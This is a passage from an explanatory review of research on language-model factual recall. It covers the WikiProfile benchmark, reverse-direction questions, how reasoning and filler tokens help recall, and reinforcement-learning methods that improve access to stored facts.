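A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but couldn't recall it. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to tell these cases apart.

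### Encoded facts and recalled facts

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The article names Love and Money first, so a forward question asks for Paterson and a reverse question asks for the band. Each fact has ten questions:

- Two test whether the model has encoded the fact. One gives the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear and asks the model to continue. The other gives the same text but ends with a question.
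- Four test recall without the article. Two are forward and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

The model answers each question eight times, and a second model marks the answers:

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The formula leaves out refusals and answers too vague to mark. A model counts as encoding a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing it only if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The encoding tests never allow written reasoning, because a model could then deduce an answer it had not stored. The recall tests are run both with and without written reasoning.

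The rule for encoding requires one success and the rule for recall requires four, so the definitions alone create some gap between encoding and recall. Sensitivity to wording does not explain the gap. Calderon and colleagues compared the two styles of wording in 104 tests and found no significant difference in any of them.

The definition of encoding depends only on a model's behaviour, so researchers can apply it to closed models. However, it can misclassify facts, because the article's text may help a model guess a name it has not stored, and a model that has stored the fact may still fail both encoding questions.

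### What 13 models stored and what they could recall

The table shows five of the 13 models, with percentages of all the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% |
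| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14% | 1% | 1% | 13% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly everything, but without reasoning they could not recall 34 and 26 per cent of the facts, respectively. Reasoning reduced these shares to 12 and 11 per cent. On the four-level scale, the facts in the fourth column are at level 2, because the same weights produce the answer when the model can use them for longer.

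Larger Gemma models seem to be better at both storing facts and recalling them, although Calderon and colleagues conclude from these models that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily become better at recalling them. Among the facts a model has encoded, the share it recalls without reasoning rises from 6 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 24, 37 and 47 per cent at 4, 12 and 27 billion. The share of all facts that a model encodes but cannot recall also rises with size, but the larger models have encoded far more facts.

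The split between encoding and recall is clearer for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare facts and 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular ones. A lack of storage capacity, which earlier researchers often blamed for failures on rare facts, can't be the main explanation here.

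All of these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data and which many other websites copy. Even its least-visited pages are therefore better covered in training data than most of what people write about, so models may encode a smaller share of the facts in other kinds of text.

### Whether recognising an answer shows a stored reverse link

GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of forward questions about the facts it had encoded and 74 per cent of reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 reasoned in writing, its accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

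The models also no longer did worse on reverse questions when they chose from four options. Reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

As with the invented celebrities, forward recall could explain these results. If the question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the options is Love and Money, a model can start from that name and recall that Paterson was its bassist. Lin and colleagues' models scored well on multiple-choice questions after the kind of training that produced no measurable reverse link in Berglund and colleagues' models, so a good score doesn't prove that the link exists.

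WikiProfile cannot show whether models store the reverse link for real facts, because both of its encoding questions have the forward answer. Calderon and colleagues did not write an encoding question for the reverse direction, since the article's text often already contains that answer, frequently as the page's title. They describe a failed reverse question as a failure to recall an encoded fact, but they have shown only that the model encoded the forward fact.

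By their figures, GPT-5 recalled about 65 per cent of its encoded facts in both directions. Together with the scores for each direction, this implies that it failed to recall about 18 per cent only in reverse, 9 per cent only forwards and 8 per cent in both directions. If the failures were independent, about 4 per cent would fail in both. So a fact that fails in one direction is somewhat more likely to fail in the other, but most failures affect a single direction. This is easier to explain if the model stores two links of different strength, as the experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest, than if it stores one link that works both ways. The evidence is indirect, because a single link could also be harder to reach from an obscure name than from a famous one.

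### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the gains from reasoning:

- **More varied answers.** Reasoning might make a model's answers more diverse, which raises the chance that one of several attempts is right.
- **Inference.** The model might work out the answer from other facts it has stored.
- **Better recall.** Reasoning might help the model reach the fact itself.

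Models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, were right on more of their eight attempts at a question when they reasoned. More varied answers would not explain this, because variety does not make a model more consistent. The larger Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, became more likely to get at least one attempt right but less likely to get most of them right, which is the pattern expected from more varied answers.

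Reasoning also helped mainly with encoded facts. The models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning helps models recall facts rather than infer them. It doesn't rule out inference, because a model that has not stored a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it.

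Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which need only one fact. They measured the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 100. If each attempt has probability p of success, this is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer with a probability of 1 per cent appears at least once in 100 attempts about 63 per cent of the time. Reasoning raised the score at every number of attempts, k, and the gap often widened as k grew. This suggests that reasoning made fairly likely answers more likely and also produced some answers that the models almost never gave without it.

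One reason reasoning helps models recall facts is the extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and lowered scores beyond that. No length of filler matched real reasoning across repeated attempts.

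The content of the reasoning accounts for the rest. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept helps people remember related ones. They extracted the facts that the model had written while reasoning and removed any that revealed the right answer or the answer the model chose. With reasoning switched off and the remaining facts in the prompt, the model did considerably better than with meaningless text of the same length.

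With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt included the list without the line about the tenth king. GPT-4 similarly found the Bible verse before a given one by counting. Each model replaced a difficult lookup with a series of easier ones, in an order that its training text probably contained.

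Priming can also mislead, because the model writes the facts itself and can get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check the facts in 100 reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4 per cent of traces whose facts were all correct and in 26.4 per cent of those with at least one error. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to both wrong facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

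### What happens during filler tokens

Greenblatt had found that filler improves two- and three-hop answers, but had not found how it does so. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined hidden states in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models processed dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. One task was to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27 to 36 per cent and DeepSeek V3's from 21 to 24. The gain was much larger on small systems of equations, which require no recalled facts. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these rose from 31 to 61 per cent.

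In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens revealed the first number mainly at the early filler tokens and the second mainly at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

The model may not use a readable number to produce its answer, so Brauer and colleagues also tested whether changing the stored data changed the answer. They took two questions that differed in one of the recalled numbers and copied the filler tokens' stored attention data, which later tokens use to read earlier positions, from one run into the other. The answer to the question that supplied the data rose an average of 70 places in the model's ranking. Copying only the 12 positions where the changed number was readable produced 93 per cent of that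 rise, while copying the remaining 41 had little effect.

The model therefore uses different filler positions for different lookups. This supports one of the two possible explanations of Greenblatt's gains, that extra positions let a model look up several facts in parallel. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in a run without filler, but spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues liken this more to ordinary single-pass computation than to written steps, though their comparison is visual and covers one task. If they are right, this would help explain why filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score but left its four-hop score near chance, since filler adds positions but no layers.

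Brauer and colleagues could also recover the hidden numbers and names without knowing them in advance. They collected the tokens that stood out most in the logit lens and asked another language model to interpret the list. Among correctly answered questions whose intermediate values could be named, such as numbers, cities or elements, this method identified those values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. The result provides little evidence about computation that has no single-word description, or about a model that has learned to disguise its work.

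### Training that makes recall easier

Developers can also train a model to reason better about facts, or to need less reasoning. Both approaches use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, showed that models don't reason about facts as well as they could. Models that already reasoned by default recalled facts slightly better when told to think step by step. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 45.2 per cent on a set of trivia questions without reasoning, 60.1 per cent with its default reasoning, and 61.2 per cent when told to think step by step. Reinforcement learning on different trivia questions then raised the score to 70.0 per cent, and the model also improved on questions from other sources.

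The reasoning changed little. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many of the newly correct cases the trained model gave the right answer sooner, so some of the gain may have come from better first guesses.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by training models that never wrote out reasoning. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, rose from 30 to 46 per cent. Prompting the original model to reason step by step gave a much smaller gain.

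The researchers also sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original models. Training repaired about 52 per cent of the failures where 9 to 16 of these answers were right, and 6 to 13 per cent where none was. When the original models had 256 attempts, they could usually find the answers that training had made reliable. Training had mostly turned unlikely answers into the most likely ones, whereas written reasoning in the study by Gekhman and colleagues reached answers that 100 direct attempts missed. The two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

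The training questions did not include the tested facts, so these gains are level 3 access. But training made almost no difference on SimpleQA, where the original models were right only 4 to 5 per cent of the time.

### Reversing newly taught facts by guessing and checking

Real facts leave open whether a model has seen the reverse in training. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, avoided this by teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then training it to reason about them. They did so in three stages:

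1. They fine-tuned the model on documents containing the new facts.
2. They showed it a few examples of useful reasoning, written by another model. In these, the reasoner recalls facts in the direction it learned them, proposes candidates and checks each one.
3. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to questions that required more than repeating a document.

Some of the facts were about invented categories like those Lampinen and colleagues had used. The tests included syllogisms and strict reversals, in which the model could answer only by reversing a single fact. The researchers taught the model a second set of categories in the first stage only, to see whether its reasoning would carry over to facts it had never practised on.

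On syllogisms, the model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as an untrained copy with all the documents in its prompt, and it kept this advantage on the second set. Lampinen and colleagues' earlier method, which adds written-out inferences to the training data, gave no benefit there. That method teaches the conclusions themselves, while reinforcement learning had taught the model how to search for them.

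Strict reversals remained much harder. The researchers taught the model facts about invented celebrities with the name first, then trained it to reverse the facts for 30 of them and tested it on 30 others. Without reasoning, it failed even with 16 attempts. With reasoning, it sometimes succeeded, more often with several attempts, but it still did much worse than the copy that had the facts in its prompt.

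In one successful trace, the question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model first recalled what each of 22 other celebrities had done, rejecting Uriah Hawthorne, for instance, because he composed an underwater symphony. It then recalled that Dominic Mullins was the free-diver, and answered correctly. Each step went from name to description, as in training, so the model needed no reverse link.

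The method fails if the model never generates the right name or misremembers what someone did. In the same trace, it credits two people with writing one mystery series and two with discovering one ancient city. Its training also included 120 prompts that asked for a random celebrity from the set. Without them, it would have had little practice producing the names it was tested on.

The celebrity test has a weakness too, because during reinforcement learning the model might recite facts about the test celebrities in its reasoning, and a reward would then strengthen those facts. The researchers guarded against this in the category tests but not in this one. They think it mattered little, because single-attempt accuracy on the celebrity test was close to that on strict reversals in the second set of categories.

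Guessing and checking could also explain why reasoning nearly closed GPT-5's gap on Wikipedia facts. A question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club narrows the search to a few bands from the right city and period, and a model can check each one in the forward direction. An invented description offers no such clues, so the model has to search the whole list. Reasoning could also produce the same improvement by priming a weak reverse link, and the WikiProfile scores are consistent with both explanations.

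### Knowing when to reason

Leading models could recall 10 to 20 per cent of the WikiProfile facts only with reasoning. They recalled most of the rest without it, so reasoning about every question would waste a great deal of computation. It would also introduce some errors. Calderon and colleagues found that models got a few facts wrong with reasoning that they had recalled without it.

Ideally, a model would reason only when its direct answer is likely to be wrong, but it would first have to judge its own recall. Calderon and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem and suggest that better direct recall could reduce the need for such judgements. A question's apparent difficulty is a poor guide to whether reasoning will help. In tests by Gekhman and colleagues, questions labelled as needing several steps gained no more from reasoning than simple ones, although only about a tenth of the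 questions had that label. The rarity of the fact and the direction of the question are better guides. Reasoning added 20 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts, against 11 for popular ones.
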